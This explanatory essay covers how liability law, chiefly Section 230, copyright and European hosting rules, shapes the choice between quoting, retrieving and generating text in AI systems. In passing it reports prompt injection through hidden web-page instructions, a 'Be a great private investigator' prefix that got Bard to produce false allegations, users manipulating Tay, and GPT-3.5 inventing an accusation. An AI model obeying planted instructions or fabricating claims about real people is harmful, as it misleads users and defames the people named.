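# Liability rules and the choice between quoting and generating in AI systems

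## Quoting, retrieving and generating, and who answers for the words

An AI system can answer a question by copying someone else's passage, retrieving documents and rewriting them, or generating text from patterns learned in training. Liability law, which decides who pays when words cause harm, often treats these methods differently because many of its rules depend on who wrote the words. A company may therefore choose a design partly for its legal consequences. Copyright law gives companies a reason not to quote, but some scholars think other American law gives them a reason to do so.

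### One question and five ways to answer it

Suppose a user asks a system what accusations anyone has made against Dana Whitlock, a fictional law professor who writes about trade secret theft. Two web pages mention her. Her university profile lists her articles and includes the sentence "Whitlock advised the company for six years." A newspaper report about the same company contains this passage: "A jury found the company liable for stealing trade secrets. Nobody has accused Whitlock of anything." The right answer is that there are no accusations.

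An old-fashioned search engine matches the words of the question against an index of pages and returns a ranked list of links, leaving the user to read the pages. The newspaper may be wrong about Whitlock, or the engine may rank it below a gossip site, but the engine adds no statement of its own about Whitlock.

A snippet is a short passage copied from one of those pages and shown in the search results. An extractive system answers only with passages copied word for word. One common method scores every word in a document for how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there, then returns the stretch with the best combined score. Such software could easily return "A jury found the company liable for stealing trade secrets" in answer to a question about Whitlock. Every word would be in the source, but the reader would come away believing something false. Quotation out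 of context like this does happen. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, describe a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure. Google's software had copied its answer from a medical page's list of things *not* to do and presented the list as advice. Google later fixed the error.

A more advanced extractive system joins several quotations. Computer scientists call this task multi-hop question answering, because the software has to go through one document to reach the next. Here it might print "Whitlock advised the company for six years" directly before the sentence about the jury. Both quotations are accurate, but together they suggest that Whitlock had a part in the theft, which nobody wrote. The method can also combine facts about two people who share a name.

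Retrieval-augmented generation departs further from the sources. The system runs a search and copies the text of the pages it finds into the model's context window (the text available to the model while it produces an answer). The model then writes a reply in new wording. Given both pages, it might write "Whitlock faced accusations of helping a client steal trade secrets," followed by a link to the newspaper. This introduces a new error called unsupported synthesis, in which the model combines real material into a sentence that none of the material supports.

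Attribution means linking a statement to a source said to support it, but the statement is grounded only if the source does support it. The sentence about Whitlock is attributed but not grounded, and Henderson and colleagues point out that the link can make matters worse, because the claim now seems to come from an authoritative publication. Even a grounded statement is false if the newspaper was wrong. Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to manipulate a model. Security researchers have built web pages with hidden instructions that change what a model does once it has fetched them. Other studies measure how often cited answers are wrong.

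Last, a model can answer from memory, with no documents in view. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) In symbols, the model treats the probability of a whole text as a product,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

and it produces an answer by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and starting again. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, borrows Google's illustration: after "peanut butter and", the word "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace". Nothing in this loop looks up a fact. In ordinary writing an accusation is what usually follows a question about accusations, so a model with no further training will tend to supply one, and since Whitlock's name keeps turning up near the words "trade secrets", the accusation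 will probably concern trade secrets. This is pure invention.

In 2023 GPT-3.5, the older of ChatGPT's two models, made this error about Lemley, a law professor who has written about trade secrets. It falsely stated that a court had held him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The newer GPT-4 did not make the mistake. Google's chatbot Bard at first declined to answer when asked what Henderson had been accused of. When the researchers put "Be a great private investigator" in front of the question, it returned detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct and made-up quotations from Henderson. Both products are long out of date, and developers have since added web search and much more training, but most current models still work by choosing a likely next word.

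A generative system composes new wording, with or without retrieval. In the technical literature on summaries, the term is "abstractive". The line between extractive and generative systems is blurry in practice. Generative models memorize some of their training text, and the more often a passage occurs in that text, the more likely a model is to reproduce it word for word. Asked for the opening of a famous speech, a chatbot may recite it exactly, with no search and no link. It may also repeat text the user has just pasted in, more or less unchanged. Henderson and colleagues therefore place these models on "something like a spectrum" from a search engine to what they call a creative engine. A product's position on that spectrum can change from one sentence to the next, which is awkward for any legal rule that depends on where the words came from.

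### Defamation and the publisher's burden

If the sentence about Whitlock is false, her natural claim is defamation. In the United States she would have to show a false statement of fact about her, publication to at least one other person, fault on the defendant's part, and usually some harm. Under the traditional rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable much as its author is, and it is no defense in itself that a newspaper printed it first. Bookshops and newsstands count as distributors and are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that what they were selling was defamatory.

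How much fault Whitlock must prove depends on who she is. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to show what American courts call actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These tests assume an editor whose state of mind a jury can examine. No employee reads a chatbot's sentence before the user does, so it isn't obvious whose knowledge should count.

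### Section 230

Quoting protected nobody under the old rule, but Congress changed that for online services in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The provision, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, forbids courts to treat such a service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Ryan lists three conditions for this protection. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, a term broad enough to include search engines and probably most chatbots. The claim must treat the defendant as publisher or speaker. And the harmful information must come from someone else.

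Most of the argument about AI concerns the third condition. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service can lose its protection by co-authoring content. Ordinary editing does not remove the protection, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021), covers a publisher's traditional editorial functions, including decisions to withdraw or even alter content. A service becomes responsible for the result somewhere between altering a text and writing one.

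To find that point, many courts use the material contribution test, which is whether the service helped create what makes the content unlawful. Two older cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) show how it works. Roommates.com, a site for people seeking housemates, had an open text box in which users described whom they wanted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site was not responsible for discriminatory things users typed there, but was responsible for its search and email tools because it had designed them to sort listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold information from confidential telephone records. Outside researchers had supplied the records, but the court held the site responsible for developing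 the content because it had paid the researchers to obtain them.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco applied the test to generated text. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) covers two suits against Meta, decided on the same day, over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that scammers wrote, and Section 230 defeated the claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's own AI tool had produced words and pictures for the advertisements, and the judge let the case proceed. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter highlight the judge's example of a scammer who asks the tool for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and gets a new line beginning "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The scammer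 did not come up with that line, and in the judge's words "it was all Meta".

The judge in *Bouck* also held that Meta could not plead ignorance by saying that it had left the review of advertisements to software rather than a person. Goldman thought the judge decided this too quickly, because the ruling skips the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

*Bouck* is weaker authority than it looks. The judge was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, other courts need not follow the ruling, and in June 2026 the same judge dismissed the case because a federal securities statute bars state-law claims of that kind. A company that loses the Section 230 defense can still win the lawsuit, because the plaintiff has to prove the underlying claim, such as defamation or fraud. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August client alert from the law firm Crowell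 & Moring, still treats it as an open question whether Section 230 covers chatbots and AI summaries.

Section 230 also protects companies somewhat less than it did. In *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from being sued (Nguyen, 2026). If a trial judge rejects the defense early on, the company therefore cannot appeal at once and has to keep litigating. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services cannot afford this and will take down users' speech to avoid it. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, so the concern applies mainly to disputed cases, which are likely to include those about AI-written answers for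 a while.

### Negligence and defective design

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the product instead of the words. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff typically argues that the product posed a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Courts used to resist applying either theory to text. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by two readers of a mushroom guide against its publisher. The readers had relied on the guide, eaten the mushrooms they picked and needed liver transplants.

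Chatbots may be getting different treatment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed wrongful death and other claims against a chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the court found a plausible duty of care based on the foreseeable risks of chatbots that imitate people. It also describes a pattern in the early AI cases, in which plaintiffs attack the design and operation of the system and Section 230 hardly comes up. In such cases, it may matter little whether the system copied a sentence or composed it. The seizure snippet consisted entirely of someone else's words, but a patient's lawyer could still argue that the software that chose them was badly designed.

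### The European hosting privilege

In the European Union, the hosting privilege, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, protects a company that stores information for its users from liability for that information as long as it does not know of the illegality. Once it knows, it must act promptly to remove the material or block access to it. A complaint from Whitlock would trigger that duty in Europe, whereas a service protected by Section 230 in the United States can generally ignore her letter. The European privilege covers only information that other people supply, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a service loses it by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. Courts can still order a protected host to stop, and German courts can issue such an order against a false statement without any finding of fault.

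### Copyright and fair use

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, because Congress provided that nothing in it shall "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". A service that copies a newspaper's paragraph may therefore have a complete defense against Whitlock's claim but no Section 230 defense against the newspaper's copyright claim.

Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts. Anyone may report in new words that nobody has accused Whitlock of anything, but copying the journalist's own sentences may require a license or a defense. The main American defense is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new; the nature of the original work; how much of it the defendant took, and how central that part was; and the effect on the market for the original. No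 fixed number of words is safe. A two-line snippet that sends readers to the newspaper fares well on the last two factors, but a long extract that they can read instead of the article does not. EU law has no general fair use defense and relies on a list of specific exceptions, including one for quotation.

These rules favor different choices for the developer who has to decide how to answer the question about Whitlock. Copying the newspaper's words makes a defamation claim easier to defeat but a copyright claim easier to bring, and rewriting them has roughly the opposite effect. The developer could also have the system decline to discuss Whitlock, which is legally the safest course but leaves the user without an answer. The cases can show which of these choices companies have made under legal pressure, and whether their users got answers that were more accurate or easier to check as a result.

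## The argument that American immunity law favors quotation over generation

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provides, so a company is more likely to be protected if it copies other people's words than if it composes its own. In 2023 Henderson and colleagues warned that this could push AI developers toward quotation even where generation would serve users better. They reasoned from statutes, court decisions and the technical literature, and did not measure what developers do. Their forecast starts from how courts are likely to treat each design.

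### How each design fares

The authors think an extractive system has the best chance of immunity because it closely resembles the search snippets that American courts have generally protected. But Section 230 would cover only the quotation, not a false impression that the software creates by where it places the quotation. The change of meaning made the seizure snippet dangerous, so the authors think courts might hesitate to grant immunity for it. The same reasoning should apply to the misleading pair of quotations about Dana Whitlock.

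A generative system that answers from memory writes the false sentence about Whitlock itself, so the company usually can't attribute the sentence to another provider. The authors think such a system is unlikely to get immunity in many cases. They allow for exceptions where it repeats a passage from its training data or text the user supplied, because this is closer to passing on other people's words. The *Bouck* ruling on Meta's AI-written advertisements fits this prediction.

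It is unclear whether immunity covers retrieval-augmented generation. If the system reads Whitlock's university profile and writes that she was a longtime adviser to the company, a judge could reasonably treat that as a summary of someone else's information. If it writes that she faced accusations that appear in none of its sources, the damaging part came from the model. A court would have to work out how much of an answer came from the sources and how much the model added, possibly sentence by sentence.

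Henderson and colleagues warn that companies may return to systems that rely heavily on other people's text "even if they are worse systems overall". In their example, a company that copies a stranger's post encouraging suicide word for word might be immune, while a company that trains its model to avoid such material might lose immunity because it is making more of its own editorial decisions. It could then face liability whenever the training fails. An extractive system is also more limited, since it cannot explain a hard passage in simpler words, for instance, or answer a question that nobody has answered in print.

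Copyright complicates the retreat to quotation, because copying text helps a Section 230 defense but hurts a fair use defense. The paper calls this "somewhat of a Catch-22". A developer can avoid it by licensing the text or quoting only out-of-copyright works, but licenses cost money and old books are little help with questions about living people.

A company that cannot know in advance what its model will write about someone has options besides quotation. It can train the model to write only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Making a model positive is easier than making it accurate. In 2023 several models could already tell positive from negative text with over 97% accuracy on a popular benchmark, while checking whether a statement is true remained an open research problem. A model trained to be positive would defame fewer people, but it would also leave out true information about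 a sexual predator, or about the crimes of a historical figure a student is studying.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how immunity could change a developer's choice. All the numbers are invented. Let

Net return = V − (1 − s)H − K,

where V is the value of the product, H is the harm it is likely to do to other people, s is the chance that Section 230 spares the developer from paying for that harm, and K is the cost of copyright claims and licenses. Leave K at zero for now.

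| | Generative | Extractive |
|---|---|---|
| Value (V) | 100 | 75 |
| Expected harm (H) | 35 | 20 |
| Chance of immunity (s) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Net return to the developer | 68.5 | 73 |
| Value minus all harm | 65 | 55 |

The developer picks the extractive system because its expected net payoff is 73, compared with 68.5 for the generative system. Society as a whole would do better with the generative system, which has a net benefit of 65 compared with 55. The two rankings differ because the developer expects to pay for 31.5 of the generative system's 35 units of harm but only 2 of the extractive system's 20, and the people injured bear the other 18.

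If both designs had a 0.1 chance of immunity, generation would win by 68.5 to 57. Quotation wins only if its chance of immunity is much higher than generation's. If generation's chance is 0.1, quotation's must be above 0.675.

Copyright can cancel the effect of immunity and reverse the choice again. In this example, quotation leads by 4.5 before copyright costs, so generation comes out ahead if quotation's copyright cost exceeds generation's by more than 4.5. If K is 2 for the generative system and 8 for the extractive one, generation leads by 66.5 to 65.

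The formula's biggest simplification is the assumption that a developer without immunity pays for all the harm. Henderson and colleagues instead expect companies to escape most defamation claims because plaintiffs will struggle to prove fault. If a developer without immunity would pay for only half the harm, generation beats quotation by 84.25 to 74. Quotation comes out ahead only if the developer would pay for roughly 85% or more. Losing Section 230 matters less when the claims it would block are hard to win. Defending against a weak claim still costs money, and an early dismissal under Section 230 avoids much of that cost. But the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision not to allow immediate appeals makes the defense less valuable to extractive systems too.

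The example also gives each product a single probability of immunity, although courts decide claim by claim and one product may quote in one sentence and generate the next. It ignores competition, even though a search company that only quotes may lose users to rivals that write fluent answers, which would push V for the extractive system well below 75. It also leaves out countries where Section 230 does not apply and the option of declining to answer.

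### When improving a model weakens its defense

The strangest part of the argument concerns training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually pay contractors to write good answers to sample questions, and they train the model to imitate those answers. They then pay annotators to rate the model's own answers and adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These methods make a model more useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

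Hiring people to write a model's example answers may weaken a company's Section 230 defense, because the company then looks more like it is creating speech for its own website. Ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction may count as other people's content, so relying on them would be legally safer but technically riskier, because users can manipulate a model. In 2016 users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce large amounts of offensive text. In *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), a short summary of the paper, Henderson wrote that current law might reward a "more hands-off approach to safety".

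The same formula can show the effect. Suppose a retrieval-augmented system has expected harm of 30 and an even chance of immunity, so that its developer expects to pay 15. Training with paid contractors cuts the harm to 24 but also cuts the chance of immunity to 0.3. The developer now expects to pay 16.8. It has made its product safer and is 1.8 worse off. (These numbers are invented as well.)

Congress wrote Section 230 partly to avoid discouraging services from moderating their users' posts, since under earlier law moderating could expose a service to liability. A similar problem can arise even without Section 230. If courts find fault only when a person at the company knew about a falsehood, the company may prefer not to check for falsehoods.

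This disincentive is probably not strong, at least for ordinary chatbots, because a developer can lose only the immunity it has, and the authors think a model that answers from memory has little. The generative system in the table causes harm of 35 and has a 0.1 chance of immunity, so its developer's expected payment is 31.5. If training cuts the harm to 28 but removes any chance of immunity, the expected payment still falls to 28. Training also raises V, because people prefer a chatbot that follows instructions. The problem is more serious for systems that stay close to their sources and start with a fair chance of immunity.

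### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

This argument assumes that generated text is unlikely to get immunity. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). If courts agreed and s were 0.9 for both designs in the table, generation would come out ahead, 96.5 to 73, and the pressure to quote would disappear.

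Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that OpenAI does not encourage people to ask for anything unlawful. She therefore compared the prompt box to the open text box on Roommates.com, for whose contents the site was not responsible. She also argued that the output consists entirely of other people's information from the web, which the software rearranges much as a search engine does when it makes a snippet. Replying to a reader beneath the article, she conceded that this second argument was not her strongest and relied more on the user's prompt.

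Miers also had practical reasons for supporting immunity. A chatbot's output depends on what its users type, so without immunity a malicious user could coax it into an unlawful statement and help start a lawsuit. Small developers could not afford many such lawsuits. She also thought that removing immunity might discourage companies from adding guardrails. Henderson and colleagues have a similar worry, but they do not want blanket immunity.

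The argument from prompts works well when the user supplies the defamatory accusation, for example by telling a chatbot to write that Whitlock stole trade secrets. It works badly when the user only asks whether anyone has accused her of something and the model makes up the answer.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, focuses on that second situation in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. Courts have protected people who copy and paste online text into their own posts. Volokh argues that someone who wrote a new defamatory post would not get the same protection by showing that each word came from a different web page. A model that assembles an accusation out of text containing no such accusation has contributed what makes the result unlawful. Volokh adds that readers will give the statement whatever credibility they give the program.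 And if the company is immune, Whitlock has nobody to sue, because no person wrote the sentence. In an ordinary Section 230 case, she could at least in theory sue the person who posted it.

*Sorry Sydney*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, goes further. It argues that a model produces new information, and that even if its users and the people who wrote its training data count as co-creators, the company remains responsible "in part", which is enough to lose immunity. It also argues that a service can't take facts from their original setting and blame the source. Someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a video repeating their false claims is liable for the new video.

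Those arguments are more convincing than Miers's where a model invents something, but they leave more doubt about accurate paraphrase. Volokh says in a footnote a program that accurately restates or summarizes existing material may still be immune. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, Miers said that a service may edit other people's content as long as the meaning does not change. She thought that if YouTube wrote a defamatory title for someone else's harmless video, the person defamed would have a viable argument against immunity.

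On this point the two are closer than their conclusions suggest. If courts ask whether a system changed the meaning of its source, a developer can keep immunity when the system paraphrases accurately, and the law favors faithful retrieval more than word-for-word quotation. That would be a much better incentive than the one Henderson and colleagues fear. A cautious company lawyer might still prefer quotation, because it is easier to show that two passages are identical than that they mean the same thing.

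Miers has since changed her mind about the statute. *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies* (Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak, December 2023) said only that "perhaps" companies could rely on Section 230 where outputs derive entirely from third-party material. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, told Reason in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that providers are at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, which puts them outside Section 230. She would like a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

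Her new position resembles that of Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who argued in Lawfare in 2023 that courts would probably treat companies such as OpenAI as providers of the content. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* notes that Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also think it does not cover ChatGPT. Their opinion does not bind a court, but no comparable authority supports the other side.

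Perault thought Congress should provide some protection anyway, because companies facing lawsuits over any prompt would greatly limit where they offered language models, and large firms could bear the costs better than startups. Public Knowledge replied that a national restaurant chain can also defend a food poisoning case more easily than a small restaurant can, yet nobody concludes that small restaurants should be exempt from liability. Its article regarded ChatGPT as mostly "a fun toy" and left room for revisiting the rules if the benefits became clear and frivolous lawsuits were holding them back. The benefits are clearer now, but companies have since offered chatbots to the mass public without any settled immunity. That is hard to reconcile with Perault's prediction and gives some reason to doubt that companies would abandon generation for quotation altogether.

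### A safe harbor for careful design

Henderson and colleagues want neither blanket immunity nor strict liability, under which a company would pay for false statements however careful it had been. Their first proposal relies on a less familiar part of the existing statute, Section 230(c)(2), which protects services that in good faith restrict access to material they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". The authors read "otherwise objectionable" as broad enough to include false and defamatory statements. They argue that a company that would not otherwise be liable for its design should not become liable because it tried to remove falsehoods.

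This would help with the training problem, but its reach is uncertain. Volokh and the law professor Adam Candeub read "otherwise objectionable" more narrowly. Henderson and colleagues themselves doubt that the provision would cover a model delivering messages the company had written by hand. Filtering an answer plausibly counts as restricting material, but writing a better answer is harder to describe that way.

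The larger proposal would replace questions about state of mind with questions about design. It makes little sense to ask what a chatbot intended, so a company would be liable for false speech only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing the risk. A company that did follow them would have a safe harbor, meaning a guaranteed defense. One such practice might be that a search engine should not use a purely generative tool when it claims to be identifying things on the internet. Another might be to correct persistent errors after a complaint. Complaint systems need care, because people have invented lawsuits and court judgments to get true information about themselves taken down. For medical advice and other sensitive subjects, the law might require disclaimers or particular techniques, including quotation. The proposal therefore leaves room for quotation where it is the safer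 design, and the objection is to a rule that rewards it regardless of safety.

A safe harbor would give developers a reason to improve their models without worrying about who wrote the words. But people defamed by a compliant system would get no compensation, and somebody would have to keep the list of standard practices up to date as they change, which they do quickly. The paper suggests that an agency could make rules, or that regulators could certify safeguards before release.

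Congress also cannot simply replace the actual malice rule for public officials and public figures with a test of good design, because the Supreme Court derived that rule from the First Amendment. The authors think such constitutional limits "seem less applicable to AIs", but Henderson, Lemley and Volokh argue in a companion paper that the First Amendment probably protects AI output. The problem is much smaller for private plaintiffs, whom the rule generally does not cover.

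### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers have mostly proposed removing immunity, and the effect on quotation depends on whose immunity they remove. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), the bill would have made clear that Section 230 immunity does not apply to claims based on generative AI. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

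In the worked example, such a law would reduce s for the generative system to zero. Its return would fall from 68.5 to 65, against 73 for quotation. After copyright costs, quotation would now have the higher return, 65 against 63. So a bill meant to make AI companies take responsibility could strengthen the incentive to copy, provided that courts did not apply it to extractive systems built on language models. Henderson and colleagues also fear that a blanket denial of immunity could spread to other technologies that depend on Section 230, or make some models impossible to offer. Reason objects that smaller companies would find the legal risk too great and prefers to let courts settle the details.

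Full repeal would have the opposite effect on the choice of design. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act*, introduced by five Republicans and five Democrats in December 2025, would end the protection for everyone. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in April 2026 the bill was still awaiting consideration by the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act also includes repeal after two years, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains. With s at zero for both designs and no copyright costs, generation is ahead of quotation, 65 to 55. Repeal would also affect much more than AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported experts' warnings that platforms might censor too much or stop moderating altogether.

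Other proposals depend less on who wrote the words. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that injured people could bring product liability claims, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers for damages. Stan reported in September 2026, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Depending on how Congress defined it, that duty could resemble the test of careful design that Henderson and colleagues want, and a company could breach it by quoting as well as by generating.

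The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which its critics see as another form of immunity. In a February 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had already cited the harm done under Section 230 as a reason not to create "a new shield for Big Tech" by overriding state laws. Current bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

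## Search snippets and suggested queries in court

The prediction that American courts will protect AI systems that only quote rests on older cases about search engines. In those cases, software selected and arranged the text without an editor's review, and sometimes the arrangement alone caused the problem. Courts outside the United States also heard cases about autocomplete, the queries that a search engine suggests as a user types. A suggested query need not appear on any website, so these cases gave judges an early chance to decide who is legally responsible for words that a company's software puts together.

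### The ellipsis in *O'Kroley*

Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a result from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarizes Texas court opinions. The snippet included the words "indecency with a child", then an ellipsis and the name of his lawsuit against someone called Pringle. O'Kroley had never been involved in a child indecency case. He sued Google and several others for $19.2 trillion without a lawyer.

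In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, explained the error in a Google search snippet. The Texas Advance Sheet listed O'Kroley's lawsuit immediately after an unrelated child indecency case, and the snippet showed the end of that case's entry and the start of O'Kroley's with only an ellipsis between them. Anyone who clicked the link could see that the cases were separate, but the snippet alone showed the crime next to O'Kroley's name. The rest of the snippet, which Goldman's *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?* reproduces in full, didn't make the separation clearer, because it continued directly into a sentence about something O'Kroley had filed in February 2012.

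O'Kroley argued that Google had done more than pass on someone else's text, because its software had removed spaces and changed the font, and the company had left the result up after he complained. The court regarded all of this as ordinary editorial work, which Section 230 protects. His better argument was about the ellipsis, which connected him to the crime. If Google was responsible for that connection, it had arguably contributed what made the snippet defamatory. The court answered that Google had not added the ellipsis, which was already in the Texas Advance Sheet's preview of the case.

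The Sixth Circuit's answer is narrower than the outcome suggests, because the court did not decide what would happen if a search engine's own software joined two fragments into a false accusation. Henderson and colleagues write that the court acknowledged a snippet could be a separate creation and protected it anyway, but the opinion contains no such acknowledgment. The opinion is also very short, and Goldman (2016), in *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230*, was surprised that the court published it.

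An earlier case is more favorable to search engines. William Murawski, who wanted to be governor of New York, sued the owner of Ask.com over a search result from a political website. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that the website listed Murawski directly below a member of the Communist Party. Ask.com left out line breaks in its results, so the word "communist" appeared on the same line as Murawski's name. According to Stanford CIS (2007), this made him look like a party member, and the judge held that Section 230 barred his claims. Immunity applied even though the search engine's own formatting had created the false impression. But other courts need not follow this trial court ruling, and it came a year before *Roommates.com*, the decision from which courts took the material contribution test.

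### Neutral software and star ratings

Two other cases show how far software could process people's words before judges treated it as an author. In *Obado v. Magedson* (District of New Jersey, 2014), Dennis Obado sued nearly twenty defendants, including Google and Yahoo, over blog posts others had written about him. The judge dismissed the claims against the search engines. As Henderson and colleagues explain, he reasoned that an algorithm applying neutral and objective criteria does not help develop the posts it finds.

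In the Ninth Circuit's *Kimzey v. Yelp!* (2016), a locksmith sued the review site Yelp after a customer gave his business one star out of five. He argued that Yelp was the author of the star rating because it had designed the rating system, and that it had created new content by promoting the review on Google. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that Yelp's overall rating only combined users' scores and that "proliferation and dissemination of content does not equal creation or development of content."

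The point about ratings is more interesting for AI. If three customers give a business one, two and five stars, the average is about 2.7, a score that none of them gave. Yelp's software calculated it, yet the court still called such a rating user-generated data. A chatbot company could argue that a summary is a kind of average in words. I doubt this argument would succeed, because the Ninth Circuit also relied on the fact that the stars added nothing to the "defamatory sting" of the customer's own words, whereas a model that invents an accusation creates the sting itself.

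American courts have become less generous about some algorithms since then. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 protects a service only when the claim concerns someone else's expressive activity. TikTok had recommended a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child who had not searched for it, and the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive activity. It left open what would happen if a user had searched for the video. Goldman objects in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that search results also come from expressive algorithms, which makes the court's reasoning hard to confine to recommendations. Ordinary search results still look fairly safe from liability. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Once Again Immunizes Google's Search Results*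 that a court easily dismissed a woman's suit against Google over a search result about her 2022 arrest.

### Google as the author of its suggestions

In May 2010 the founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics typed his name into Google. Autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug", the German word for fraud. The founder, whom the court identified only as R.S., said he had no connection with Scientology and had not defrauded anyone. He also said no search result connected him with either word.

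The appeals court in Cologne found nothing defamatory in the suggestions. It thought users would take them to mean only that other people had searched for these combinations, or that the words appeared somewhere on the linked pages, which was true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that Google designs its suggestions to be useful, so users expect the suggested words to relate to the name they typed. The suggestions therefore implied a factual connection between R.S. and fraud or Scientology, which the court had to assume was false at this stage of the case.

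The BGH also held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Users had typed the earlier queries, but Google's program had analyzed them and combined the words, so the hosting privilege did not apply. In 2011 a Munich appeals court had rejected a similar claim because, as the lawyer Bahr reports, it thought a fully automated process merely reproduced other people's searches. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) later agreed with the BGH, holding in *6Ob26/16s* (2016) that a search engine operator is responsible for an algorithm it developed itself.

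The BGH said that Google could not be blamed for developing autocomplete, a lawful business activity, but might be at fault for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Google therefore had to act only once it knew of a violation, typically because the person affected had complained, whereas one might expect an author to be liable from the moment of publication. Once it knew, Google had to prevent such violations in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached this duty.

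### A lighter duty for search results

The BGH's *VI ZR 489/16* (2018) dealt with ordinary search results. The plaintiffs, who worked in IT services, had been insulted online in a dispute connected with an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop linking to the insults, install a filter against certain combinations of words and pay compensation, but they lost on every point.

The court held that the search results were not Google's own content because other people had put the material online and Google had not adopted it by indexing it. The court also gave search engines a lighter duty than services that host posts. A host can usually ask the author of a post to respond to a complaint, but a search engine normally has no relationship with the author. If the law demanded too much of search engines, their operators would tend to remove anything doubtful, and lawful material would become practically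 impossible to find. Removing a link also hides the whole article, even if only one sentence is unlawful.

Google therefore had to act only after a specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. The court's examples included child pornography, calls for violence, clear cases of mistaken identity and material that a court had already finally ruled against. Most defamation disputes are less obvious, because someone has to examine the facts and the context. The insults in this case were very harsh, but they related to a real dispute, so they were not an obvious violation.

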